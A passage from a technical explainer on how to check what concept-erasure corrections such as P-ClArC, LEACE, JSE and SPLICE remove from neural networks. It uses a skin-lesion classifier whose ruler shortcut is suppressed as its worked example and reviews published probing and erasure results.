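The four groups show for which patients the model has become less accurate, but not which evidence it has lost. To find the missing evidence, an engineer can list the legitimate concepts, here the lesion's border, colour and diameter, and train a probe for each on the uncorrected activations. After the correction, the engineer tests these probes again without retraining them, which is why they are called frozen probes. The engineer also trains and tests a new set of probes on the corrected activations.

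The two-axis classifier, which P-ClArC corrected along the badly estimated ruler direction (0.6, 0.8), shows why both probes are necessary. The frozen probe uses the border axis and classifies a border as irregular if the value is 1 or more. The retrained probe uses the same axis, but retraining can change the threshold, for example to 0.16.

| Photograph | Border value before | Border value after | Frozen probe | Retrained probe |
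|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, no ruler | 0 | 0 | Smooth | Smooth |
| Smooth, with ruler | 0 | −0.96 | Smooth | Smooth |
| Irregular, no ruler | 2 | 1.28 | Irregular | Irregular |
| Irregular, with ruler | 2 | 0.32 | Smooth (wrong) | Irregular |

When only the frozen probe fails, the information is still there but has moved or weakened. If the correction left the network's head unchanged, the head has the same problem, because it was also trained on the old activations. Retraining it may restore accuracy. If both probes fail, retraining a linear head won't help, although a more flexible one might still recover the concept.

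A retrained probe can also look more reliable than it is. In the example, it classifies all four photographs correctly, but the nearest smooth and irregular lesions are now 0.4 units apart instead of 2. If the ruler were slightly more prominent, with a value of 2.5, an irregular border would read 0.08, which is below the new threshold, and the probe would misclassify it as smooth.

A frozen probe is most informative when the correction edits the activations of a finished network. If the correction retrained the whole network, the representation of every concept may have changed, and the new head will have adapted to those changes. A frozen probe's failure is then weak evidence that a concept was lost, and only the retrained probe is a fair test.

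In a real network, the engineer would compare the probes' accuracy. These percentages are again illustrative:

| Concept | Before | Frozen probe after | Retrained probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 95 | 52 | 54 |
| Border | 88 | 76 | 87 |
| Colour | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| Diameter | 82 | 66 | 67 |

The correction has made rulers hard to detect without affecting colour. Border information is now encoded differently, but a retrained head could probably recover it. Diameter has become much harder to read by any linear method. The engineer could then look at the 20 clean melanomas that the classifier now misses. If most of them are large lesions with few other warning signs, the loss of diameter information could plausibly explain the misses.

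The probes need balanced data. Otherwise, a border probe may rely partly on the ruler and lose accuracy when the correction removes the ruler, even if the border information is intact. Joshi and colleagues trained and tested their probes on balanced data for a similar reason.

One study trained new classifiers to measure what INLP, a repeated projection method, removed from RoBERTa-large along with the target feature. After each round of projection, the researchers trained one linear classifier to detect the feature and another to do the main task. They reported accuracy on the rarer examples that went against the correlation, because the removal affected those most. When the feature was shared words, the classifier could still detect it until about round 300, after which detection and main-task accuracy both fell sharply. Because the task classifier was newly trained, a new linear head could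 not have prevented the drop in task accuracy. Removing an irrelevant punctuation mark that the researchers had added to the data made no significant difference to the main task.

Accuracy can also be too coarse a measure for a concept that is very easy to detect. When Joshi and colleagues trained the network on balanced data, a probe's accuracy at detecting the punctuation mark fell only from 100% to 97.7%. But compression, which measures how much the activations shorten a description of the correct labels, fell from 47.6 to 10.2, so the mark had become much harder to extract. Someone who measured only a probe's accuracy could likewise miss a large loss for an obvious medical concept.

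### Readable information that the model doesn't use

A probe can detect information that the network does not use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that predicts words. A linear probe on its activations could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the most common answer. But when the researchers deleted this information, the model's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six grammatical properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much the deletion harmed the model.

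The drop in the diameter probe's accuracy might not matter to the skin classifier's diagnoses if the classifier never relied on diameter. The engineer can check this by deleting the diameter direction from the uncorrected network and seeing whether the diagnoses change. Similarly, a border probe that still works after the correction doesn't show that the diagnosis still depends on the border. To test that, the engineer can edit test photographs to make the borders more ragged and see whether the corrected network's melanoma score changes.

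### Comparing the damage with random deletions

Deleting anything from a network can make it worse, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions and compared the results. If the random deletions did as much harm, the comparison gave no evidence that the model was using the property.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three of the properties. Besides INLP, they used mean projection, which computes one direction for each category from the averages and deletes all the directions at once. The table shows two properties, a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence and its part of speech in broad categories such as noun and verb. Without deletion, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

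| Experiment | Property | Directions deleted | Accuracy | Accuracy with random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar, INLP | Relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Elazar, INLP | Part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Dobrzeniecka, INLP | Relation | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Dobrzeniecka, INLP | Part of speech | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Dobrzeniecka, mean projection | Relation | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
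| Dobrzeniecka, mean projection | Part of speech | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In the first row, accuracy fell by 87 points, but deleting random directions also lowered it by 82. This version of BERT has only 768 activations per word, so removing more than 700 directions leaves fewer than 68 for the model to use. In the repeat experiment, INLP did less harm than random deletions for two of the three properties. Mean projection did more harm than its random control every time, so its results are better evidence that BERT uses the properties.

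An engineer working on a skin classifier can compare how much the border and diameter probes are harmed by deleting the ruler direction and by deleting random directions. If random directions do just as much harm, the problem is the number of deletions, and the engineer should delete fewer. If the ruler direction does more, it probably overlaps with the medical concept, and the engineer needs a better estimate of the direction or a method that doesn't rely on one.

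The random-direction control is easy to pass when a method deletes only a few directions. Deleting twelve random directions lowered BERT's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so almost any meaningful deletion would lower it more. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a random direction usually captures only a small share of the variation. A stricter control would use random directions whose deletion changes the activations as much, on average, as deleting the ruler direction does. If none of 99 such deletions harmed the diameter probe as much as deleting the ruler direction did, the chance of such a result from a random direction would be about 1 in 100.

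Elazar and colleagues also ran a control that restored the deleted property. They added it to the edited activations as a separate input and trained the model's final step to use it. If the deletion had removed only that property, accuracy should recover. For part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, above its original level. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, and they concluded that INLP had removed unrelated features as well.

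This method could help separate intended from collateral loss in the clinic. The engineer would give the corrected classifier a yes-or-no entry for the ruler and retrain its head. The ruler information could account for any accuracy that came back, and any remaining loss would point to collateral damage. The uncorrected classifier should get the same entry and retraining, because Elazar and colleagues found that this alone added 3 to 4 points. The retrained classifier is useful only for measurement, since it has the shortcut back. Even a full recovery wouldn't rule out collateral damage, because the ruler entry can make up for lost medical evidence if the two are correlated.

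### Do the other concepts stay unchanged?

Besides deleting a direction, one can test whether it holds a single concept by swapping its value between two examples. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *RAVEL* with a language model's knowledge about cities and other subjects. To test a direction, or group of directions, that was supposed to represent a city's continent, they replaced its value for Paris with its value for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French.

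They score each method on two quantities. Cause is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to its new value. Isolation is the share of answers about other attributes that stay correct, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is their average:

Disentangle = ½ × (Cause + Isolation)

The average of Cause and Isolation can be misleading. A method that changed nothing would score about 0% on Cause and about 100% on Isolation, for an average of about 50%. Replacing the model's entire representation of the city scored lower than that, at 40.5%, on cities and other subjects the method had not seen, and the best method scored 60.1%. Cause and Isolation should therefore be reported separately.

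For the skin classifier, the engineer would swap the ruler value between photographs and read the results with probes. In the two-axis example, the melanoma without a ruler is at (2, 0), and the benign lesion with a ruler is at (0, 2). With the correct ruler direction, giving the melanoma the other photograph's ruler value moves it to (2, 2), so the ruler appears and the border stays the same. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), the melanoma moves to (2.24, 0.32). This direction fails both tests because the border changes slightly and the ruler barely appears.

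Some concepts may be impossible to separate in a given network. Huang and colleagues found that none of their five supervised methods could change a city's country without affecting its language, or its latitude without affecting its longitude. Language and continent, however, could be separated. If several methods fail on the same pair of concepts, the overlap is more likely to lie in the network than in one method's estimate. The result can also depend on the layer tested. Isolation for the country attribute rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so an engineer who finds an overlap at one layer should try others.

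Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, measure isolation with frozen probes. Their benchmark tests sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break activations down into many separate features. In targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the features most relevant to one concept and see how the probes for all the concepts respond. They repeat this for every concept in turn. The score is

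average fall in the targeted probe's accuracy − average fall in the other probes' accuracy

(The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the description makes clear that a high score is good.)

In the illustrative table of probes, the ruler probe fell by 43 points and the three medical probes fell by 12, 1 and 16, an average of 9.7. The score for the ruler would be about 33 points. It would be the same if each medical probe had fallen by 9.7 points, which could matter much less than losing 16 points on diameter. Erogullari and colleagues found differences that didn't show in the average when they forced a network's concept directions to be at right angles. The average AUC for detecting the concepts changed little, while the AUC for "pale skin" rose and the one for "young" fell. An audit should therefore report each legitimate concept separately.

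### Comparing with a model that never had the shortcut

The clinic's original classifier is a reasonable baseline for photographs without rulers, where it had no ruler to rely on, but a poor one for melanomas photographed with rulers, because nobody knows how many of the 150 it would have caught from the lesion alone. To estimate that number, the engineer can train a reference model with the same design on photographs without rulers, or on data in which rulers are equally common among melanomas and benign lesions.

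Suppose the reference model catches 128 of the 160 melanomas with rulers. The original classifier caught 150 and the corrected one catches 125, so most of the drop looks like intended loss. Suppose the reference model also catches 112 of the clean melanomas. That is close to the original classifier's 110 and well above the corrected classifier's 96, which supports the suspicion of collateral loss.

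Karvonen and colleagues use a similar comparison in a test called spurious correlation removal. They train a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. They then switch off features related to gender and test the classifier on balanced data. Its score is

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (reference accuracy − accuracy before)

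where the reference is a classifier trained directly on the intended task. If removal raised accuracy from 60% to 75% and the reference reached 95%, the score would be 15/35, or 0.43. The missing 20 points could come from gender information that survived or from information about the profession that didn't, and the score can't distinguish them.

The corrected model may differ from the reference even if the correction destroyed nothing. The original classifier may never have learned the medical signs well, like the networks that relied on chest drains, and the correction may only have exposed that weakness. Comparing probes on the original network, the corrected one and the reference can help, since the correction can't have removed a concept that the original network never represented well.

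A correction can also destroy legitimate signal without producing a gap between the two models. If the engineer made the reference data by cropping out the rulers, the reference model also lost the scale they provided and perhaps the edges of some lesions. Both models would then lack the same signal, so comparing them would not reveal the loss. Leaving out every photograph with a ruler creates a different problem, because the reference model would have fewer melanomas to learn from and might be too weak a standard.

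Balanced training data also don't guarantee equal performance across groups. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on sentence pairs with many shared words, with each answer equally common. The model did poorly on pairs with few shared words, although shared words didn't correlate with the answer in its training data. The two kinds of pair may require different skills, such as recognising synonyms in one and using general knowledge in the other. A reference model in the clinic could similarly do worse on one group because that group's lesions are harder to diagnose.

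The reference model is also a different network, so some of its errors will differ by chance. Training several reference models from different random starting weights and comparing their diagnoses would show how large that variation is. Comparing isolation scores requires more care. Karvonen and colleagues found that features from a language model with random weights scored higher on targeted probe perturbation than features from the trained model. They warn that such comparisons may mislead, because probes on the untrained model were less accurate to begin with.

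## Which ways of suppressing a concept direction do less damage?

P-ClArC edits every photograph, so if an audit finds that clean ones have lost legitimate signal, the simplest remedy is to stop editing them.

### Correcting only when needed

Bareeva and colleagues call their version of this R-ClArC, with R for "reactive". The network first classifies the photograph as usual. A rule then determines which artifacts to suppress, if any, and the head runs again on the edited activations. A class rule applies the correction only if the network first predicted a diagnosis associated with the artifact. A detector rule applies it only if a linear classifier finds the artifact in the activations. The engineer can also require both conditions.

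The researchers suppressed band-aids, skin markings and reflections in three networks trained on ISIC 2019. Their class rule covered band-aids if the first answer was an ordinary mole, reflections if it was a benign keratosis, and markings in both cases. These are the accuracies on clean photographs, in per cent:

| Network | Uncorrected | Suppressed everywhere | Class rule | Detector rule | Both rules |
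|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |

When the correction applied everywhere, EfficientNet-B0's F1 score fell from 82.0% to 8.5%, and its accuracy was 51.5%. Those are the scores of a network that gives every photograph the same one of the eight possible diagnoses. Both rules together kept the F1 at 81.2%.

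Suppressing more artifacts does more harm. In the computer-generated dataset with ten classes of birds, Bareeva and colleagues suppressed all ten artifacts that appeared with class 0. Accuracy on clean birds fell from 93.3% to 3.6% for ResNet18, from 91.8% to 4.6% for VGG16, and from 86.6% to 10.7% for EfficientNet-B0. ResNet18 still classified every bird with an artifact correctly, but all of those birds belonged to class 0, so it was probably predicting class 0 for everything. With the rules, accuracy on clean birds stayed at or above 92.6% for ResNet18, 87.6% for VGG16 and 82.9% for EfficientNet-B0.

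Deleting the ten artifact directions could be so destructive because most of them were entangled with the classes. In EfficientNet-B0, eight of the ten had a cosine above 0.7 or below −0.7 with the average direction of at least one class, so deleting them removed much of what distinguished the classes.

### Where the rules fail

A class rule leaves some clean photographs unprotected. In the two-axis skin classifier, it would correct every photograph that the classifier first calls melanoma, including the melanoma without a ruler at (2, 0). If the engineer used the bad direction (0.6, 0.8), the correction would still make the classifier miss that melanoma. A ruler detector would protect the photograph because it contains no ruler.

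The green-box experiment had the same problem, because the rule applied to every bird the network put in class 1, with or without a box. ResNet18's accuracy on clean birds fell from 98.8% to 40.1%, the same drop as with no rule. The detector rule kept accuracy at 97.6%.

Detectors also make mistakes. Their accuracy on held-out skin photographs ranged from 91.8% to 100%. Suppose the example clinic's ruler detector is right 95% of the time. It would miss 20 of the 400 photographs with rulers and wrongly flag 80 of the 1,600 without, so about one in six of the photographs it selected for correction would have no ruler.

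Missed artifacts mattered most when Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every test photograph. VGG16's accuracy was 20.1% without correction, 56.8% with suppression on every photograph, and 27.6% with the detector rule. In ResNet18, the detector rule lowered accuracy from 50.1% to 46.2%, while the class rule raised it to 59.5%. Neither rule was better in all the experiments, so an engineer would have to test both.

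A correction that doesn't work can also leave accuracy on clean images high. In the green-box experiment, VGG16 correctly classified 27.3% of the birds with boxes before the correction, and no rule raised that figure. The class rule also left its accuracy on clean birds unchanged.

A rule also does not protect valid features in the images it selects. EfficientNet-B0 originally recognised 97.0% of the class 0 birds with artifacts, but at most 1.5% with either rule or both applied. Some of that loss may be intended, because class 0 differs from three other classes only in the beak, and the artifacts gave the network an easier clue. But the network's F1 on clean birds also fell, from 83.1% to about 74%. Completely losing one of the ten classes would cause a drop of about that size, so the network may no longer have recognised class 0 even without an artifact.

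The corrections often reduced reliance on the artifacts only slightly. Bareeva and colleagues measured reliance by tracing each prediction back to the pixels and calculating the share of relevance that fell on the artifact. On the real skin photographs, that share fell from 9.1% to 8.2% in ResNet18 with suppression everywhere, and to between 8.3% and 8.6% with the rules. The share need not fall to zero, since an artifact that covers 8% of the picture would receive 8% if relevance were spread evenly. Even so, Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing a single direction may not be enough.

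### Finding how the artifact moves the activations

The best direction for detecting an artifact can differ from the direction in which the artifact moves the activations. Suppose bright reflections are the artifact and white patches in the lesion are legitimate signal. One neuron responds equally to both, and a second responds only to the patches. A reflection moves the activations along (1, 0), because it affects only the first neuron. But a classifier that detects reflections must subtract the second neuron from the first to avoid mistaking patches for reflections, so its direction is (1, −1).

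In *Navigating Neural Space* (2024), Pahde and colleagues address this by reversing the prediction. Instead of predicting the concept from the activations, their method predicts the activations a from the concept label t, which is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it isn't. It chooses the vectors w and b that minimise

Σ ‖a − t·w − b‖²

The solution for w, called a pattern-based direction, is half the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. If white patches are equally common in both sets of photographs, they cancel out in the difference, and w points along (1, 0).

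The choice affects what remains after the deletion. This table leaves out any constant shift that is the same for every photograph:

| Photograph | Before | Classifier direction (1, −1) deleted | Pattern direction (1, 0) deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection only | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| White patch only | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Both | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) |

Deleting the classifier's direction makes a reflection look like a faint white patch. Deleting the pattern direction removes the reflection completely, but it also removes the patch from the first neuron, though the patch can still be read from the second.

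Pattern directions also avoid the tilt that Kumar and colleagues found in balanced samples. In the earlier example with four training photographs, the largest-margin classifier had the direction (0.6, 0.8). The two photographs with rulers average (0, 1.75) and the two without average (0, −1.75), so the pattern direction is (0, 1). This direction is correct only because rulers are equally common with smooth and irregular borders in that sample.

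Bareeva and colleagues tested the pattern direction and the classifier's direction on pairs of images that differed only in an added artifact. For each pair, they measured the cosine between the estimated direction and the actual change in activations. For the green box in ResNet18, the average was 0.82 for the pattern direction and 0.10 for the classifier's. The pattern direction was closer to the actual change in 21 of 24 comparisons across networks, artifacts and ways of collecting examples.

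The three exceptions all came from EfficientNet-B0, with directions estimated from ordinary skin photographs. The pattern directions for band-aids and skin markings had cosines of −0.08 and −0.01, so they were almost unrelated to the artifacts' actual effects. Estimating them from artificial pairs raised the cosines to 0.45 and 0.44. An engineer who can paste the artifact onto clean photographs should do so, even if the archive contains plenty of real examples.

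The damage described above occurred even with better estimates. Every correction in those experiments, including the one that cut EfficientNet-B0's accuracy to 51.5%, used pattern directions from artificial pairs.

### Should concept directions be forced apart?

Erogullari and colleagues estimate many concept directions at once and penalise overlap between them. Their method minimises

estimation error + α × Σ cos²(angle between two directions)

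where the sum runs over all pairs of different concepts. The penalty is zero when every pair is at right angles. The engineer can also give chosen pairs a larger weight, for example those that overlap most.

If the overlap comes from a bad estimate, the penalty can help. In the two-axis skin classifier, the estimated ruler direction leans 37 degrees towards the border axis, and making it perpendicular to that axis would correct it. But the penalty may turn the border direction instead. If it turned both directions by half the correction, the ruler direction would still be 18 degrees off. The border would then keep 60% of its weight, and the classifier would detect the melanoma photographed without a ruler.

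The right value of α depends on the network. In a VGG16 network trained on CelebA, values between 0.0001 and 1 produced directions almost exactly at right angles to one another. On average, these directions also detected their concepts slightly better than directions estimated separately. With larger values, detection got much worse. A very large α makes the estimation error irrelevant, so the method can produce directions that are at right angles but don't represent any concept.

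Erogullari and colleagues used their hair-colour classifier to test the effect on shortcut removal. They had added a timestamp to 40% of the blond portraits in its training data and 0.5% of the others. They had also added a white box to 50% of the portraits with a timestamp and 10% of those without, so that the estimated directions for the two artifacts would overlap.

P-ClArC with the ordinary timestamp direction improved accuracy slightly on stamped portraits but reduced it substantially on clean ones. With the direction from the penalised method, the network did well on both. Maps of the pixels that contributed to each direction showed that the ordinary one responded to both the timestamp and the box, while the penalised one responded mainly to the timestamp.

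This was a favourable test because the timestamp and the box are separate objects, linked only by the sampling. Reflections and white patches are harder to separate because they activate the same neuron. In the two-neuron example, their true directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1) respectively, 45 degrees apart. If the penalty turned the reflection direction until it was at right angles to the patch direction, the result would be (1, −1), the classifier's direction from the table. Deleting that direction would preserve the white patches but leave half of each reflection in place, so part of the shortcut would remain.

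Some concepts also overlap in meaning. On CelebA, "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" have similar directions. A smile often opens the mouth and raises the cheeks, so a smile direction that excluded both would describe something narrower than a smile. Before making two directions orthogonal, an engineer can add the artifact to clean photographs and see how the activations change. If the activations move along the overlapping direction, the overlap is in the network, and an orthogonal direction would misrepresent it.

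### Changing the activations as little as possible

P-ClArC measures an artifact and subtracts it along the same direction. Using a different direction for each step solves the problem of the shared neuron. The engineer can measure the reflection by subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's, then subtract that amount from the first neuron only. A reflection at (1, 0) moves to (0, 0), a white patch stays at (1, 1), and a photograph with both moves from (2, 1) to (1, 1), the same as a patch alone.

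Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such an edit automatically. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) explain in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that no linear classifier can detect a concept whose covariance with every activation is zero. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Many edits meet this condition, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new.

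To find it, LEACE first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated with one another. It deletes the concept's direction in this rescaled space, then reverses the rescaling. For a single yes-or-no concept, and with activations measured from their average, the result is

a′ = a − c (f·a)

Here c is the vector of covariances between the activations and the concept, and f is the best linear detector, scaled so that f·c = 1. In the example, c is (1, 0) and f is (1, −1). The vector c points the same way as the pattern-based direction, so LEACE differs from P-ClArC in how it measures the concept.

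LEACE worked perfectly here because reflections and patches were uncorrelated. Now suppose that border and ruler values vary equally across an archive and have a correlation of 0.8. The covariance vector for the ruler is then (0.8, 1), and LEACE turns each photograph into

(border − 0.8 × ruler, 0)

A melanoma with border 2 and ruler 2 now has a border value of only 0.4. The guarantee makes this unavoidable because photographs with rulers tend to show more irregular borders, so an unchanged border value would help a linear classifier predict whether a ruler is present. To prevent that, the edit has to lower the border value when there is a ruler. Requiring the diagnosis to be independent of rulers had the same effect in the example clinic.

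### Estimating the artifact and the task together

Joint subspace estimation (JSE) gives up the guarantee to preserve more of the main-task signal. Holstege and colleagues (2024) train two linear classifiers at once, one for the artifact and one for the main task, and require their directions to be at right angles. Each concept may occupy several directions, so the method repeats this step. It sets aside the main-task directions it finds before choosing an artifact direction, then removes that direction and searches for the next.

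JSE deletes a direction only if it passes two statistical tests. The direction must predict the artifact better than always guessing the most common answer, and it must predict the artifact better than it predicts the main task. INLP applies only the first test, which is why it also deletes evidence of melanoma.

Holstege and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds, using a network trained on data in which bird and background matched 90% of the time. They retrained the last layer after each correction and tested on data without the correlation. Where the table gives two percentages, each is for one type of bird:

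| Method | Bird matches background | Bird doesn't match | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4%, 92.0% | 77.5%, 72.9% | 86.7% |
| INLP | 71.8%, 79.7% | 89.8%, 92.7% | 82.0% |
| LEACE | 61.1%, 78.6% | 91.1%, 95.4% | 78.5% |
| JSE | 91.9%, 88.8% | 89.6%, 89.6% | 90.4% |

LEACE and INLP reversed the shortcut. The uncorrected network did worst on birds with unusual backgrounds, but after LEACE it did worst on birds with their usual backgrounds, the most common images in training. The formula border − 0.8 × ruler would have this effect, because a ruler would lower the score for the diagnosis it used to support. JSE gave nearly equal accuracy in all four groups.

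JSE's advantage depends on how strongly the concept is correlated with the task label. When bird and background matched only half the time in training, worst-group accuracy was between 87% and 88% for all four versions. On CelebA, with hair colour as the task and sex as the concept to remove, worst-group accuracy at a 90% match was 74.4% for JSE, 59.6% for LEACE and 55.3% without a correction. JSE also lost accuracy as the correlation grew, down from 80.9% with no correlation.

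JSE did no better than LEACE on a language task in which the model had to recognise contradictions and the artifact was a pair of exclamation marks. Holstege and colleagues suspect that training had made the two concepts overlap in the network. JSE has the same weakness as the orthogonality penalty because it assumes that the concepts occupy directions at right angles, or at least that enough of each does. It also needs every training example to be labelled for both the main task and the artifact, and other linear classifiers may still detect the artifact afterwards.

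### Preserving the covariance with the label

SPLICE, which Holstege and colleagues proposed in their 2025 paper, keeps LEACE's guarantee but adds a second condition. If P is the matrix that edits the activations, z the concept and y the label, the two conditions are

P × Cov(a, z) = 0 and P × Cov(a, y) = Cov(a, y)

SPLICE makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents linear classifiers from detecting the concept while keeping the covariance between the activations and the label exactly the same. No such edit exists if the concept and the label covary with the activations along the same direction, because the edit would have to both delete and preserve that direction.

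The second condition cannot bring back information that the first has removed. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the only quantity that survives is border − 0.8 × ruler, whichever method the engineer uses. Suppose the label covaries with the activations in the same way as the border does. LEACE shrinks that covariance, and SPLICE restores it by scaling up the surviving quantity. If the head still adds the two activations and reports melanoma at a score of 1 or more, the scores change as follows:

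| Photograph | Border, ruler | Before | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with ruler | 2, 2 | 4, caught | 0.4, missed | 2, caught |
| Melanoma without ruler | 2, 0 | 2, caught | 2, caught | 10, caught |
| Benign lesion with ruler | 0, 2 | 2, false alarm | −1.6, correct | −8, correct |
| Benign lesion, slightly ragged border | 0.3, 0 | 0.3, correct | 0.3, correct | 1.5, false alarm |

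With SPLICE, the model detects the melanoma it misses with LEACE, but it also mistakes a small irregularity for melanoma. The correlation here is 0.8, which gives a scaling factor of 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8. At a correlation of 0.95, the factor would be about 10. SPLICE therefore distorts the activations most when the label is hardest to preserve.

### Biographies of professors

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues published in 2019. It contains more than 350,000 short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Researchers use it to study whether a model that predicts a person's profession relies on their gender, which is correlated with many professions.

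The experiment reduced the task to deciding whether someone was a professor. The researchers drew several training sets in which "professor" went with "male", and "not a professor" with "female", 50% to 90% of the time, depending on the set. They trained the language model BERT on each set, erased gender from its last layer, retrained the final classifier and tested it on biographies without the correlation.

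As the correlation increased, SPLICE outperformed LEACE on average and in the worst group. It also outperformed SAL (spectral attribute removal), which is the same as mean projection for a yes-or-no concept. At 90% correlation, LEACE kept only 7% of the covariance between the activations and the "professor" label, measured by squared length, and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLICE kept all of it, as it is designed to do.

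On the full dataset, where gender and profession are less strongly linked, the choice of method mattered much less. Without retraining, the classifier's accuracy was 81.3% before erasure, 81.1% after either LEACE or SPLICE, and 78.4% after SAL. LEACE and SPLICE also only slightly narrowed the gap between men and women in the model's success at recognising a profession, from 14.2 percentage points to 12.1 and 12.4 respectively.

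### Stereotypes and facts in Llama

Retraining the last layer of a large language model often takes too much compute, so the effect of an erasure on the existing layer matters more. Holstege and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions from three Llama models while keeping factual information about gender. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress" because the meanings of those words include a gender.

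The table shows how much a one-unit rise in a score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means the score has no effect.

| Model | Score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Fact | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
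| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SAL, LEACE and SPLICE all removed the influence of the stereotype and overshot slightly, with values ending below 1. SAL also removed most of the factual effect. SPLICE left a larger factual effect than LEACE in every model, but in both Llama 2 models it raised the effect well above the original. LEACE therefore stayed closer to the original factual effect in those two models, while SPLICE did so only in Llama 3.

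The scaling in the ruler example may explain this. If the stereotype and factual scores are correlated among the professions used to compute the edit, SPLICE has to scale up what remains after removing the stereotype. Editing several layers can increase the effect. After edits to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factual value rose from 15.71 to 78.17 with SPLICE and to 26.12 with LEACE.

A stronger factual effect may do no harm when the question is whether a waitress is a woman. In a medical classifier, the same change would make the model treat an irregular border as much stronger evidence than it did before the correction. That could raise sensitivity but produce more false alarms, so the engineer would need to recheck the threshold.

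SPLICE also had mixed results on Winobias, a test that includes sentences such as "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because he won the lottery." The model has to name the person the pronoun refers to, whether or not the answer fits a gender stereotype. SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of the three models. But it did worse in Llama 2 7B as the researchers applied it to more layers, perhaps because it had to preserve covariances with 40 professions. The researchers say they have no theory of when preserving the covariance should help.

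### When the choice of erasure stops mattering

If the engineer can retrain the final layer, the differences between LEACE, SAL and SPLICE may disappear. Holstege and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that, after retraining, any two projections that delete the same subspace lead to identical predictions for every input. The theorem applies to a linear or logistic classifier trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), provided that the training loss has a single best solution.

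In the two-neuron example, a white patch of strength p has activations (0, p) after SAL deletes the reflection and (p, p) after LEACE. Both contain the same information, so a retrained head can adjust its weights to give the patch the same score in either case. In general, a reversible linear transformation connects the two sets of activations, and the new head's weights can compensate for it.

With regularisation, the size of the remaining signal matters. In the ruler example, SPLICE enlarges the signal, so the head can make the same predictions with smaller weights. The usual penalty on squared weights is about 13 times lower than after LEACE. A regularised head will therefore use the signal more readily after SPLICE, which could explain SPLICE's advantage on the professor task. Holstege and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared when they made the regularisation very weak.

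By the theorem, the loss of linear information after the head is retrained depends on which subspace the correction deletes, so an engineer still has to choose that subspace. In the ruler example, LEACE, SAL and SPLICE all delete (0.8, 1), because the archive links rulers with irregular borders. An engineer could instead compute the covariances after reweighting the photographs so that rulers are equally common among melanomas and benign lesions. If that also removes the correlation between ruler and border, the deleted direction becomes (0, 1) and the border stays intact. LEACE and SPLICE then make the same edit, so they give the same results even with a frozen head. However, the edited activations will still help predict rulers among the clinic's actual patients, because the border is still correlated with rulers in that group.

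## Is it safer to delete a named concept or a single learned feature?

Erasure methods have to find the shortcut among unnamed activations. A concept bottleneck model already has a named score for each concept, and often computes the diagnosis as a weighted sum of those scores. An engineer can then remove the ruler by setting its weight to zero. This leaves the other scores unchanged, whereas a projection can alter them.

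The original bottleneck models need training images labelled for every concept. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, build a bottleneck from a finished network instead. They compute a direction c for each concept, usually from 50 pairs of images with and without it, and turn an image's activations a into a score:

score = (a·c) / ‖c‖²

They then train a linear classifier on the scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.

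Such a bottleneck can lose accuracy before anyone deletes a concept. With eight clinical concepts, its AUC on one set of ISIC skin photographs was 73.6%, compared with 82.1% for the original network. The original network may have gained the extra 8.5 points from medical signs outside those eight, or from artifacts. A hybrid version adds a second classifier with access to all the activations and reached 80.1%, but a concept deleted from the bottleneck can still affect its predictions through that classifier.

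### What a single weight can contain

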